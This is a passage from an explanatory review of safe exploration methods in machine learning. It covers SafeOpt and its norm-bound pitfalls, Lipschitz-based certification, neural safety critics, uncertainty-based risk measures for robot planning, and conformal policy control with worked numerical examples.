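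The algorithm first tested combinations close to the starting point, then took larger steps to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the most promising area. In 30 experiments, it found a much smoother and faster controller without trying any unsafe combinations. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with the combination with the most uncertain prediction, and that combination makes the drone unstable.

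The drone trials show that the method can work on hardware, but they don't test the theorem. The program used β = 2 rather than the value the proof requires, and 30 safe trials on one drone are too few to show that failures are rare. Sui and colleagues had also tested SafeOpt on stored data, including film ratings and the muscle responses of rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt made very few unsafe choices in those tests, while an ordinary algorithm soon made some.

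### Where the safe set stops growing

SafeOpt's safe set eventually stops growing, and the equilibrium result of Yang and colleagues describes that point for agents that move through a series of states. Their agent starts with an uncertain model, which lists every next state that might follow each state and action. The agent may take an action only if every listed outcome leaves it in a state from which it can stay safe forever. The largest set of such state-action pairs is its feasible zone.

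The algorithm finds the largest feasible zone under the current model, collects data throughout that zone, deletes every outcome that the data rule out, and repeats. Yang and colleagues prove that the model never becomes less certain and the zone never shrinks. The process ends at an equilibrium where neither can improve the other.

They also prove that the zone cannot grow unless data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside it. Suppose the agent has already found the largest zone its model permits. Any larger zone would include a new action with at least one listed outcome that might lead to harm. To add that action, the agent has to rule out that outcome without trying the action. The evidence has to come from actions it has already taken, together with some assumption that connects them to the new one.

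Yang and colleagues assume a limit on how much the next state can change when the state or action changes slightly, which connects the outcomes of similar states and actions. A Gaussian process makes this connection through its kernel. The robot with separate estimates for its five routes had no such connection.

The zone at equilibrium can be much smaller than the truly safe zone. In simulations, the agent never violated a constraint, and it found 100% of the truly safe zone in a simple motion task, 96% in a steering task and 52% in a pendulum task. Part of the shortfall may come from an approximation in the program.

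The result also depended strongly on the assumed cap. In the simple motion task, where the true cap was 1.73, the agent found the whole zone when it assumed 1.90 but only about 1% of it when it assumed 2.00. It did equally badly when the area it knew at the start was too small. Yang and colleagues advise designers to start with a high cap and lower it gradually, but never below the true value. Designers therefore need some information about the true value from another source.

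### What happens when the bounds are wrong

The theory of SafeOpt is sound, but Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2024) argue that its guarantee has not carried over into practice. As far as they know, every implementation had replaced the β from the proof with a rule of thumb, typically a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. The theoretical values were often so large that the agent could hardly explore. The guarantee no longer applies when these constants are used, though they may work well in many applications.

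Fiedler and colleagues tested whether this matters by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a function with a norm of 10, using the correct kernel, β = 2 and random safe starting points. The agent tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With the β from the theory and the correct norm, no runs were unsafe, although the chosen δ of 0.01 would have allowed about 100. They also used the theoretical formula with the upper bound on the norm set to 2.5, and 1,338 runs were unsafe.

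The function in that example was an especially hard one. Across 100 such functions, with 10,000 runs each, the average rates were much lower:

| Version of SafeOpt | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
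| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

*The score of the setting that looked best at the end, as a share of the distance from the threshold to the true maximum.

The 4% is an average over functions, but an engineer has only one function and doesn't know whether it is easy or hard. The engineer also can't tune β by trial and error, because the trials could be unsafe. Setting a very high norm bound as a precaution often prevents exploration altogether, as the last row shows. Safety also depends on the other assumptions. When Fiedler and colleagues made the kernel's length scale four times too long, about one run in ten was unsafe.

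Fiedler and colleagues' most serious objection is that nobody currently knows how to get a bound on the RKHS norm from engineering knowledge, such as a robot's weight, its top speed or how sharply a motor responds. Mathematicians can express the norm in many ways, for example through a function's frequencies, but Fiedler and colleagues found none that turns such knowledge into a number in realistic cases. Engineers therefore can't even tell which value would be cautious.

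### Why the agent's own data may not reveal the error

A norm bound that is too low is more of a problem because the agent may not discover the error during its trials. The agent collects data only where the model already predicts safety, and the function may be well behaved there. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, note that sudden changes are to be expected in the unsafe areas.

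They give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a resting point by a number a at each step. If a is 0.9999, the system slowly returns to rest, but if a is 1.0001, it drifts away exponentially. After 100,000 steps, the distance has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 in the first case and grown by about the same factor in the second. An agent that tested only values of a well below 1 would see no sign of this change in behaviour.

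The walking robot could have the same problem. A curve with a norm of 1.2 passes through its readings of 12 degrees at 2 km/h and 11 degrees at 2.5 km/h. Suppose the robot's legs begin to resonate just above 2.5 km/h and its true margin at 3 km/h is −10 degrees. Any curve that passes through all three points has a norm of at least 6.2. But the first two readings would be the same without the resonance, so they don't show that a norm bound of 2 is too low. With β = 2, the program certifies 3 km/h as safe and the robot tips over.

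With a valid norm bound, β would have been above 6.2, and the lower bound at 3 km/h would have been below −13 degrees. This would have prevented the accident but also kept the robot at 2 km/h from the start.

Data can show that a norm bound is too low, if no curve within the bound fits the readings, but not that it is high enough, because the function may always change more abruptly where the agent hasn't looked. Surprising readings don't widen the confidence bounds, since σ depends only on where the agent has measured. The original SafeOpt also never removes settings from its safe set, so if invalid bounds lead it to certify an unsafe setting, that setting can stay certified.

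### Valid bounds and a cap on steepness

One remedy is to use the valid β in the code, which Fiedler and colleagues do with a newer formula that can be computed directly from the data. Their algorithm, Real-β-SafeOpt, produced the results for the three norm bounds in the table. It had no unsafe runs when the norm bound was correct or too high, so it solves the problem of arbitrary constants. But it still needs a norm bound, and even with the correct one, 30% of its runs never got started.

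Their other proposal, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. It certifies a new setting x′ if some tested setting x with measurement y satisfies

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error and L is again the cap on steepness, known as a Lipschitz constant. The proof takes two lines. The true score at x is at least y − E, and between x and x′ it can fall by at most L times the distance. If both limits are correct, the agent never tries an unsafe setting, with no exception for bad luck. The Gaussian process still determines which certified setting to try next. An error in it can waste trials, but it can't make them unsafe, so engineers are free to adjust β.

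Suppose the walking robot's measurements are off by at most 2 degrees and its margin changes by at most 15 degrees per km/h. The reading of 12 degrees at 2 km/h guarantees a margin of at least 12 − 2 − 7.5 = 2.5 degrees at 2.5 km/h, so the robot may try that speed. The reading of 11 degrees at 2.5 km/h then guarantees at least 1.5 degrees at 3 km/h, so the robot may try that speed too.

In the comparison on 100 functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, and only 0.02% of its runs never got started. Its final performance was 90.9%, better than every version of SafeOpt in the table. But Fiedler and colleagues computed the cap from the true functions and added 10%, so the test shows how well LoSBO works with a good cap but doesn't measure how easily engineers could find one. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that it eventually finds the best reachable setting.

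An engineer can at least reason about a cap on steepness. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physics or a detailed simulation. But the cap has to cover the steepest drop the agent could run into. If the robot's legs resonate as described above, its margin falls by 21 degrees between 2.5 and 3 km/h, or 42 degrees per km/h. A cap of 15 would then be too low and the robot would tip over, while a cap of 42 would keep it at 2 km/h.

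Researchers disagree about whether the cap can be estimated from data. Yang and colleagues recommend a statistical method that does so using the steepest changes in an existing dataset. Fiedler and colleagues consider such estimates unsuitable when no failure is acceptable, because the trials that produce the data must already be safe. An existing dataset avoids that objection only if it includes the dangerous region, for instance because it comes from a simulator or past accidents.

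### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues also rely on the norm, as SafeOpt does, but they estimate it during the run. After each trial, their program generates 1,000 random functions that agree with all the measurements so far, up to noise. It calculates each function's norm and uses a value near the top of the range as the bound. A neural network provides a second estimate, which can raise the bound but not lower it. The random functions vary widely when there are few measurements, so the bound starts high and falls as measurements accumulate and the functions become more alike.

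The program also calculates separate norms for small regions around the measurements. A single norm for the whole range of settings would have to cover distant cliffs that the agent will never approach, and this would make it too cautious everywhere. (Conformal methods avoid the norm bound entirely and recalibrate the agent's risk estimates from data instead.)

The estimated bound was too low for two of 200 artificial functions. In another test, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings with an assumed norm of 1 and failed to find the best setting in time with an assumed norm of 25. The new method found it without an unsafe trial. It also improved the controllers of six simulated machines without violating the safety limit, while SafeOpt with a low norm bound repeatedly crashed a simulated lunar lander. On a real pendulum, the new method tuned the controller in 30 trials, all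 safe.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. With the settings used in the experiments, the guaranteed probability of a completely safe run is only about 89%. The guarantee also assumes that the true function's norm behaves like another random draw from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the function. The 200 artificial functions were built in much the same way as the random ones, so they could hardly test that belief. If the random functions rarely include a sudden resonance at 3 km/h, their norms will be too low for a robot that has one, and the robot's readings at lower speeds will not correct the error.

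## Neural networks that predict failure while a robot learns

SafeOpt tunes a few settings of a machine between trials. A robot learning to walk or handle objects must instead choose an action many times a second from dozens of sensor readings or a camera image, and a bad action may not cause harm until several steps later. The harm model for such a robot is usually a neural network, which can handle these inputs but has no bound like SafeOpt's on how wrong it can be about actions the robot has never tried.

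These robots use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its state, takes an action and receives a reward, such as a point for each metre walked. An episode ends when the agent finishes the task, runs out of time or fails. A learning program adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The robot acts almost at random under its first policy, so without protection it fails often.

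### The safety critic

A safety critic is a neural network trained to predict the probability of future failure from a state and an action. Labelling each action with what happened at the next step isn't enough, because an action can make a fall unavoidable long before the robot falls. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, therefore train the critic to agree with its own prediction one step later:

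Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)].

Q(s, a) is the predicted probability of failure after action a in state s. I(s) is 1 if the robot has failed and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that the policy takes there. The discount γ is a number below 1 that gives distant failures less weight. For each recorded step, the program computes both sides of the equation and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference. After a fall, the estimate rises first for the last action before it, then for progressively earlier actions.

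The discount makes the critic underestimate distant harm. With γ = 0.9, an action that always leads to a fall scores 0.9 if the fall comes at the next step, 0.73 if it comes after three steps and 0.098 if it comes after 22. A limit of 10% would let the robot take the action that leads to a fall after 22 steps. Actions nearer to the fall would score above the limit, but by then the robot may have no safe action left.

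The critic protects the robot by filtering its actions.

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The critic estimates the probability of failure.
3. If the estimate is below a limit, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the policy proposes another.
4. If no proposal passes, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimate.

This makes the critic's feedback one-sided.

### Every new policy changes the critic's data

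The a′ in the training equation comes from the policy, so the critic estimates how dangerous an action is if this policy makes all later choices. For example, stepping onto a narrow bridge is dangerous for a robot that stumbles but fairly safe for one that has learned to balance.

Srinivasan and colleagues warn that data from old policies can make a critic too pessimistic. Suppose an early policy fell on 40% of its bridge crossings and the current one falls on 2%. If the stored data contain equal numbers of crossings by both, a critic trained on the recorded outcomes estimates the risk at about 21%. A filter with a 10% limit then stops the robot at the bridge, so no new crossings replace the old ones. Srinivasan and colleagues train their critic on a small store of recent episodes, all collected with the filter switched on.

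The critic can also miss harms when the policy changes. A faster gait takes the robot into states that no earlier policy reached, where the critic has to extrapolate. The safety proof in *Learning to be Safe* rules out this problem by assuming that the critic is exact for every state and action in its training data, and that those data cover everything the robot meets later. Srinivasan and colleagues say their experiments don't rely on these assumptions.

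### Where the first systems got their failures

A safety critic can't learn what failure looks like without examples of it. Three systems from 2020 got them in different ways.

Srinivasan and colleagues' system, SQRL, trains the critic on an easier task where failures are acceptable, then uses it as a filter on the real task. During the easier task, the robot prefers actions just under the limit, which gives the critic more data near the boundary between safe and unsafe. A simulated four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then at 0.4 m/s. While learning the faster gait, it fell in about 5% of episodes with the critic and about three times as often without it. On a harder task, in which a robot hand had to turn a cube, SQRL dropped the cube less often than the other methods but was too cautious, and an unfiltered agent ended up turning the cube better.

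For *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) recorded deliberately risky behavior before training. They steered the agent into the nearest obstacle from many starting points, or moved a gripper clumsily near blocks that could topple. The critic learned to predict risk from these recordings. When the predicted risk of an action was later too high, a second policy, trained only to lower that risk, took over until the danger had passed.

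In simulation, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times as high as with the next best method. On a real surgical robot arm that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was about three times as high, though with only three runs per method. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the staged failures from training on a task with blocks, performance dropped sharply. It dropped much less when the critic and the recovery policy learned only from the staged data. So on this task, the critic learned more from failures that people staged than from the robot's own filtered experience.

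Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, had no separate source of failures. Their agent learned from its own failures during training, and it was the only one of the three whose critic overestimated harm on purpose. The training loss has an extra term:

α × (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over actions the current policy would choose).

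Because the program minimises the loss, this term pushes estimates up for actions that the policy now favours and down for actions that are common in the data. If the network could set each estimate freely, the estimate for an action would change by

α × (current probability of the action / its share of the data − 1).

If α = 0.05 and an action makes up 10% of the data but the policy now chooses it 30% of the time, its estimated risk rises by 0.05 × (3 − 1), or ten percentage points. An action with a true risk of 4% is then estimated at 14%, and a filter with a limit of 10% blocks it. Because the filter blocks it, the action stays rare in the data, and its estimate stays too high for as long as the policy keeps proposing it.

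With the extra caution, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agent had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods across five simulated tasks and earned about as much reward. But it still failed often at first, even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, because the critic had had little training. Stricter limits also slowed learning. If α is too large, no action passes the filter and the agent stops. To avoid this, the program stops after 100 rejected proposals and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, so the promised limit doesn't hold early in training.

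They also prove a bound on the failure rate of each new policy, but it is too loose to explain these results, so the evidence for the method is experimental. The method limits how much the policy can change at each update, so that the robot keeps visiting states the critic knows. The bound guarantees a failure rate below the chosen limit if the overestimate is large enough to offset that change. With γ = 0.99 and the worst-case values in the proof, even the largest possible overestimate offsets only tiny changes, such as turning left 50.5% of the time instead of 50%.

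### Agents that learn to stay put

Even without a filter, an agent can also become too cautious if failures early in training are penalized heavily enough. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) attribute this to primacy bias, the tendency of a neural network to stay influenced by what it learned first. A few early penalties make the agent avoid large areas, much as in the hot stove effect.

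They demonstrate this on an island grid where the agent must reach a goal, and stepping into the water ends the episode with a large penalty. A standard agent explored at first, then gave almost every state and action a low value, even those far from the water. It ended up stepping back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When Mani and colleagues added the distance to the nearest water to the agent's input, it learned to tell risky squares from safe ones and reached the goal.

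In another experiment, Mani and colleagues varied how often the agent was allowed to fail. A simulated robot hand had to turn a pen, and they limited the fraction of episodes in which it could drop the pen. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also turned it less well. At a limit of 0.01, or one drop in a hundred episodes, it learned nothing about the task and stopped moving.

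This shows that a strict limit can produce an agent that protects itself by doing nothing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of early penalties, because the limit applied throughout training and keeping still may have been the easiest way to meet it. A direct test would remove only the early penalties and keep the same limit afterwards. Mani and colleagues did try making an agent forget its early experience by periodically resetting its network. The resets led to many more failures on the island without much better performance, because the agent also forgot where the water was.

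Their remedy gives the policy more information instead of forbidding actions. A separate network, trained on the agent's recent episodes, estimates how likely a failure is at different numbers of steps ahead, and the policy receives these probabilities as an extra input. With one standard algorithm, the hand's average score rose from 4,154 to 7,176, and the number of drops during training fell from 6,667 to 4,797. Results varied a lot between the five runs, but performance also improved on the other tasks. In a driving simulator, the success rate rose from 9% to 47%, and total collision penalties fell by about a quarter.

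The prediction still comes from the agent itself. It depends on thousands of failures, so it suits a simulated robot hand better than a real one. It also covers only a limited number of steps ahead, so, as Mani and colleagues note, it would rate the start of a long one-way track as safe even if the track always ends in disaster.

### Critics that disagree before a failure

A critic may be wrong in unfamiliar states, so it helps to be able to detect them. A common method is to train an ensemble, which is several networks that start from different random values and learn from the same data. The networks' predictions tend to agree where the data contains many examples and differ where it contains few, so their disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

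Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, used such an ensemble for an agent meant never to fail. They first trained a safety policy in simulation, where they could start the agent in any state. Then they froze that policy and trained a second one to reach goals. The safety policy took over if its path back to a safe state was too long according to the critics' pessimistic forecast, which was based on the worst 10% of outcomes.

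The tests used a simulated drone and a cart that balances a pole. Both are unstable, so an agent can't avoid failure by doing nothing. The worst of 12 cart runs had 27 failures in 500,000 steps, and the worst of nine drone runs had seven in a million steps. Some runs had none. An agent without the safety policy failed far more often, but it reached about 98% of the cart's goals, compared with 70% for the protected agent. With a stricter switching threshold, the cart never failed but reached few goals.

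Most of the difference between the cart's runs came from the safety policy's training. One trained safety policy had no failures in three runs, while another had more than 25. In every failure of the cart, the safety policy was already in control, so the agent had detected the danger but switched too late or to a policy that could not handle it. Thananjeyan and colleagues found the same in most of their tasks.

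Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues plot one failed episode, which they call typical, in which the critics disagreed sharply before the failure. This suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states, and an agent that monitored disagreement might have switched in time. But the system didn't use disagreement to decide when to switch. The single episode also doesn't show how often the critics disagreed when nothing went wrong, so we can't tell from it how many false alarms such a warning would cause.

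### When avoiding uncertainty led to more collisions

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested a robot that does act on disagreement among the networks in its ensemble. These networks predict the robot's next state, whereas the critics for the cart predicted how soon the cart would be safe.

A simulated robot had to cross a ten-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It measured distances with lidar, a sensor that sends out beams of light, but it couldn't directly observe how the obstacles were moving. A world model, meaning a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, had learned from 200 recorded episodes. At every step, a planner used the world model to simulate 50 random sequences of ten actions. It chose the sequence with the lowest cost and took its first action. Apart from a small penalty for large movements, the cost was

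distance to the goal at the end + λ × risk.

Wang kept the world model and the planner fixed and compared four ways to measure risk. The first was model uncertainty, the disagreement between predictions of the next state. The second was a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps, each labelled by whether the robot collided on the next step. The third and fourth were based on lidar distances, and measured the distance to the nearest obstacle along the simulated path and the time until an obstacle would be closer than 40 cm. Each cell in the table comes from 200 episodes, with the same starting positions and obstacles for every measure.

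| Risk measure | Collisions at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | How well it separates collisions from safe steps* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | not reported |
| Distance to nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

*The chance that a random collision step gets a higher score than a random safe one. Guessing would give 0.50.

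Penalising uncertainty led to more collisions because the world model was most uncertain in open areas with little training data, rather than in dangerous places. Once the robot had seen a moving obstacle nearby, the obstacle's effect was easy to predict, so uncertainty was low. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was slightly negative.

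This can mislead a planner that has to choose between an open yard and a narrow corridor. Suppose the yard path ends 3 metres from the goal, with an uncertainty of 0.5 and a 2% chance of collision, and the corridor path ends 4 metres from the goal, with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a 30% chance of collision. Without a risk term, the planner picks the yard because it ends closer to the goal. With λ = 5 and uncertainty as the risk, the total is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 for the yard and 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 for the corridor, so the planner picks the corridor, which has the lower total. With the chance of collision as the risk, the totals are 3.1 for the yard and 5.5 for the corridor, so it picks the yard.

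Making the world model more accurate also did little to reduce collisions. When one type of model was trained on 400 episodes instead of 25, its prediction error fell by more than two thirds, but its collision rate only fell from 16% to 14%. All four types of model that Wang tested were well calibrated, but a calibrated forecast of where the robot will be may not show whether that place is dangerous.

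The experiment provides good evidence that uncertainty was a poor measure of risk in this setting, and weaker evidence that using it increased collisions. At λ = 5, the gap between model uncertainty and the collision predictor was far too large to be due to chance. But Wang reports no significance test for the rise from 26% to 34%, which amounts to 16 more collisions in 200 episodes. If the two sets of episodes had been independent, chance alone would produce a gap of that size in about 8% of experiments. The starting rate of 26% also doesn't match any of the four models, whose collision rates elsewhere in the study are 12%, 14%, 18% and 38%.

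The experiment used a single simulated setting in which the robot could see only part of what mattered. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better when the robot can observe everything and a small change in action can't suddenly cause a collision. The models also learned from a fixed set of recordings, so the experiment tested the risk measures without letting them affect what data the models learned from next.

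The two best results also depended on information that other agents may not have. A distance sensor measures the danger of a collision almost directly, but no comparable sensor exists for many other harms, such as a floor about to give way. The collision predictor is easier to adapt to other harms, but it needs recorded collisions, and a robot that learned only from its own filtered actions would have few of them.

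Wang recommends checking any risk measure against recorded outcomes before using it, and rejecting it if it would score below 0.65 in the last column of the table. This check is easy to run and would have ruled out model uncertainty as a risk measure here. But if the recordings come from a robot that already avoids what its harm model predicts is dangerous, the check, like a calibration score, can't show whether those predictions were right.

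### Where uncertainty did help

Other studies have found that agents make better decisions when they use a model's uncertainty. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues showed in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that agents often plan badly because their world models are poorly calibrated. With recalibrated models, a simulated running robot reached the best performance then known using half as much data as the leading method. The study was about reward, so it supports calibrating world models but does not show that uncertainty indicates harm.

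ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses uncertainty for safety differently from the penalty Wang tested. The agent considers all the world models that are plausible given its data, and it may follow a plan only if the plan respects the safety limit under the most pessimistic of them. Among the plans that pass, it prefers those that would teach it the most, so it seeks out uncertainty where it expects no harm.

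Suppose the robot's predicted position in the yard could be off by half a metre, but the nearest obstacle is three metres away, so even the worst plausible outcome is harmless. In the corridor, the prediction could be off by only ten centimetres, but the wall is five centimetres away, so the worst plausible outcome is a collision. A penalty on uncertainty favours the corridor, while a pessimistic forecast of harm rules it out. The forecast requires a model of which states are harmful as well as where the robot will go.

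ActSafe's safety proof resembles SafeOpt's and has similar weaknesses. It requires a calibrated model, dynamics that are regular enough to learn, and a safe way to begin. In the experiments, a warm-up of 200,000 steps first supplied data for the model, so the results show that an agent can explore safely when its model already has a lot of data, which is easier than starting with none.

SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues, 2026) starts safely because a cautious policy, trained beforehand, takes over when the predicted harm is too high. Engineers can train this policy in a simulator or on existing recordings. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on simulated tasks and on a real remote-controlled race car. The car test is stronger evidence than simulation alone because the car's true behaviour could differ from the engineers' assumptions.

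The fallback also means that the harm model has to detect trouble early enough for the older policy to rescue the car, but doesn't have to find a safe action itself. The guarantee fails in any situation where the older policy is unsafe. The balancing cart had this problem, since it failed only after its safety policy had taken over.

### What a perfect filter would cost

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that safety filters, despite their reputation, don't have to make agents worse at their tasks. With a good enough filter, an agent can train without failing and still end up performing as well as the best safe policy. In the paper's simulated tests, filtered agents had no violations during training and ended up doing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

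The argument has three steps.

1. The filter replaces every action that could make failure unavoidable with a safe one, and it allows every action that the best safe policy needs.
2. The best safe policy therefore behaves the same with the filter as without it, so the filter removes nothing of value.
3. For the learning program, the filter is just part of the environment. Any method that eventually finds the best policy in an ordinary environment will also find the best one here.

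The first step assumes that the filter already identifies dangerous actions correctly. A safety critic that is still learning raises false alarms, like the delivery robot's about the wooden bridge, and these can block actions that the best policy needs. It also misses some harms, so failures still happen during training. The third step assumes that the filter stays fixed, but a critic changes as it learns, and the agent's environment changes with it.

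The theorem also applies only to failures that an agent can avoid with certainty. In the delivery robot's town, every route carries at least a 1% chance of a fall, so a filter of this kind would have to keep the robot at home. And the theorem covers only final performance, so the agent may take much longer to reach it.

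## Conformal policy control, which recalibrates for the agent's own changes

Engineers can rarely check the assumptions behind SafeOpt's bounds, and a safety critic has no such bounds. Conformal methods work with any model, even a bad one, and use held-out data to measure how far off it tends to be. Conformal Policy Control, which Prinster and colleagues introduced in 2026, applies this idea to an agent that keeps changing its behaviour and therefore the data it collects.

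### Conformal prediction

Suppose a self-driving car predicts a pedestrian's path and needs a safety distance around it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method for setting that distance.

1. Engineers record N pedestrians whose paths played no part in training the predictor.
2. For each one, they note the largest gap between the predicted and the actual position.
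3. They sort these gaps from smallest to largest and pick the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate they can accept.
4. The car keeps clear of everything within that distance of the predicted path.

With 99 recorded pedestrians and α = 10%, the safety distance is the 90th smallest gap. The next pedestrian's gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the pedestrian stays within that distance with a probability of at least 90%. This holds regardless of how people walk or how good the predictor is, though a bad predictor leads to a larger distance. With fewer than nine recorded pedestrians, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, and the recipe gives no finite distance.

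The argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from the same population meet this condition, but it fails if the old cases are recordings from a quiet street and the car will drive past a school.

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to losses other than missed predictions. Engineers add one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the calibration data, then adjust a setting until the average loss is within the tolerance. The imaginary case stands in for the next real one, whose outcome is still unknown. If 4 of 99 calibration cases ended in harm, the adjusted estimate is (4 + 1)/100 = 5%.

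### When learning changes the data

An agent that learns from its records and then acts differently breaks exchangeability. Researchers call this feedback covariate shift. The mix of cases changes because of what the agent learned, whereas in ordinary covariate shift it changes for some outside reason, such as a move to another city. Prinster and colleagues credit Fannjiang and others with first formalising the problem in 2022, for scientists who train a model on measured molecules and then use it to design new ones.

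This causes two problems. The new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration data, and that new distribution depends on chance in the calibration data. A robot that happened to fall rarely in the cobbled alley will use the alley more, so its past luck affects both its risk estimate and how many future crossings the estimate applies to.

Unlike a car in an unfamiliar city, the agent knows exactly how likely its old and new policies are to take a given action, though it may not know how the world will respond. Conformal Policy Control relies on these probabilities.

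### From a safe policy to a bolder one

The method works in rounds.

1. A policy with an acceptable level of risk acts for a while. The agent records its situations, actions, rewards and harms, and sets some of the records aside for calibration.
2. A training program uses the other records to produce a new policy that earns more reward. It can use any training method and may ignore safety.
3. The agent considers a range of compromises between the two policies. Each gives action a a probability proportional to min(new(a), β × safe(a)), where new(a) and safe(a) are the two policies' probabilities for that action. A very small β reproduces the safe policy and a very large one the new policy.
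4. Starting from the smallest β, the agent estimates the risk of each compromise from the calibration records. It weights each record by the compromise's probability of taking that action, divided by the probability under the policy that collected the record. It also adds an imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest weight that any action could have.
5. The agent raises β until the estimate exceeds the tolerance, then keeps the last β that passed.
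6. To act, it uses rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β × safe(a)/new(a)). If it rejects the action, it draws again.

Suppose the safe policy takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. A causes harm in 1% of cases and B in 20%, so the policy's overall risk is 2.9%. The new policy takes B half the time because B earns more. If 1,000 calibration records from the safe policy match these rates exactly, they contain 9 harms from 900 uses of A and 20 harms from 100 uses of B. The new policy would take A 0.56 times as often and B five times as often, so the 9 harms count as 5 and the 20 count as 100. The estimate is therefore 105 harms in 1,000, or 10.5%, which equals the new policy's true risk. The agent can calculate this without running the new policy.

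If the tolerance is 5%, B's share b has to satisfy 0.01(1 − b) + 0.2b ≤ 0.05, so b can be at most about 21%.

| β | Share of B | Estimated risk | Estimate with the imaginary record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 17% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 1.33 | 21% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 29% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 50% | 10.5% | 10.9% |

The 21% limit does not include the finite-sample margin that the imaginary record adds. With that margin, B's share can rise to about 20%. With only 100 records in the same proportions, it could rise to about 14%. At β = 1.33, the agent would accept every A it draws from the new policy and about 27% of the Bs.

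### Why the boldest policy that looks safe is riskier than it looks

Reweighting gives an unbiased estimate for a policy fixed in advance. But this agent uses the estimates to choose its policy, so it faces the same selection bias as a bandit learner that picks the option that looks safest.

In the example, suppose B had caused only 14 harms in its 100 uses. Without the imaginary record, the agent would let B's share rise to 31%, and the true risk would be 6.8%. If B had caused 26 harms, the agent would stop at 16%, and the true risk would be 4.0%. The lucky sample raises the risk by 1.8 percentage points, while the equally unlucky one lowers it by only 1.0. Averaged over all the results B's 100 uses could have had, the true risk of the chosen policy is 5.2%, which exceeds the tolerance. With the imaginary record, the average is just under 5.0%.

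The imaginary record works here because its weight grows as the policy gets bolder. It also helps that the agent searches from cautious policies to bold ones and stops at the first failure. When there are many actions, estimated risk doesn't always rise steadily with β, so a very bold policy might pass by luck even though more cautious ones failed. The agent stops before it reaches that policy.

Prinster and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and 1 and a tolerance α below one half, the average loss is at most

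α + (1 − α)ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration record replaces another. If α is 5% and a replacement typically changes β by 1%, the bound is 5.95%. So the guarantee is slightly weaker than the declared tolerance, and it is stronger when no single record has much influence.

The proof also requires exact weights. After several rounds, the weights depend on every order in which the agent could have collected its records, which is too many to compute. The program instead treats all past records as draws from one mixture of the past policies. The proof does not cover this approximation, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

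### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the search from cautious to bold without any change of policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, and a filter removed every claim whose confidence score fell below a threshold. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. This share can rise when the filter gets stricter. If one of an answer's five claims is false, the share is 20%, but a stricter filter that leaves only the false claim and one true claim raises it to 50%. Standard conformal risk control assumes that a more cautious setting never increases the loss, so its guarantee doesn't apply. Prinster and colleagues tried 20 tolerances between 0.5% and 10%, with 25 random splits of the data. Their method kept the average share of false claims within the limit at every tolerance, and it kept at least as many true claims as the two alternatives.

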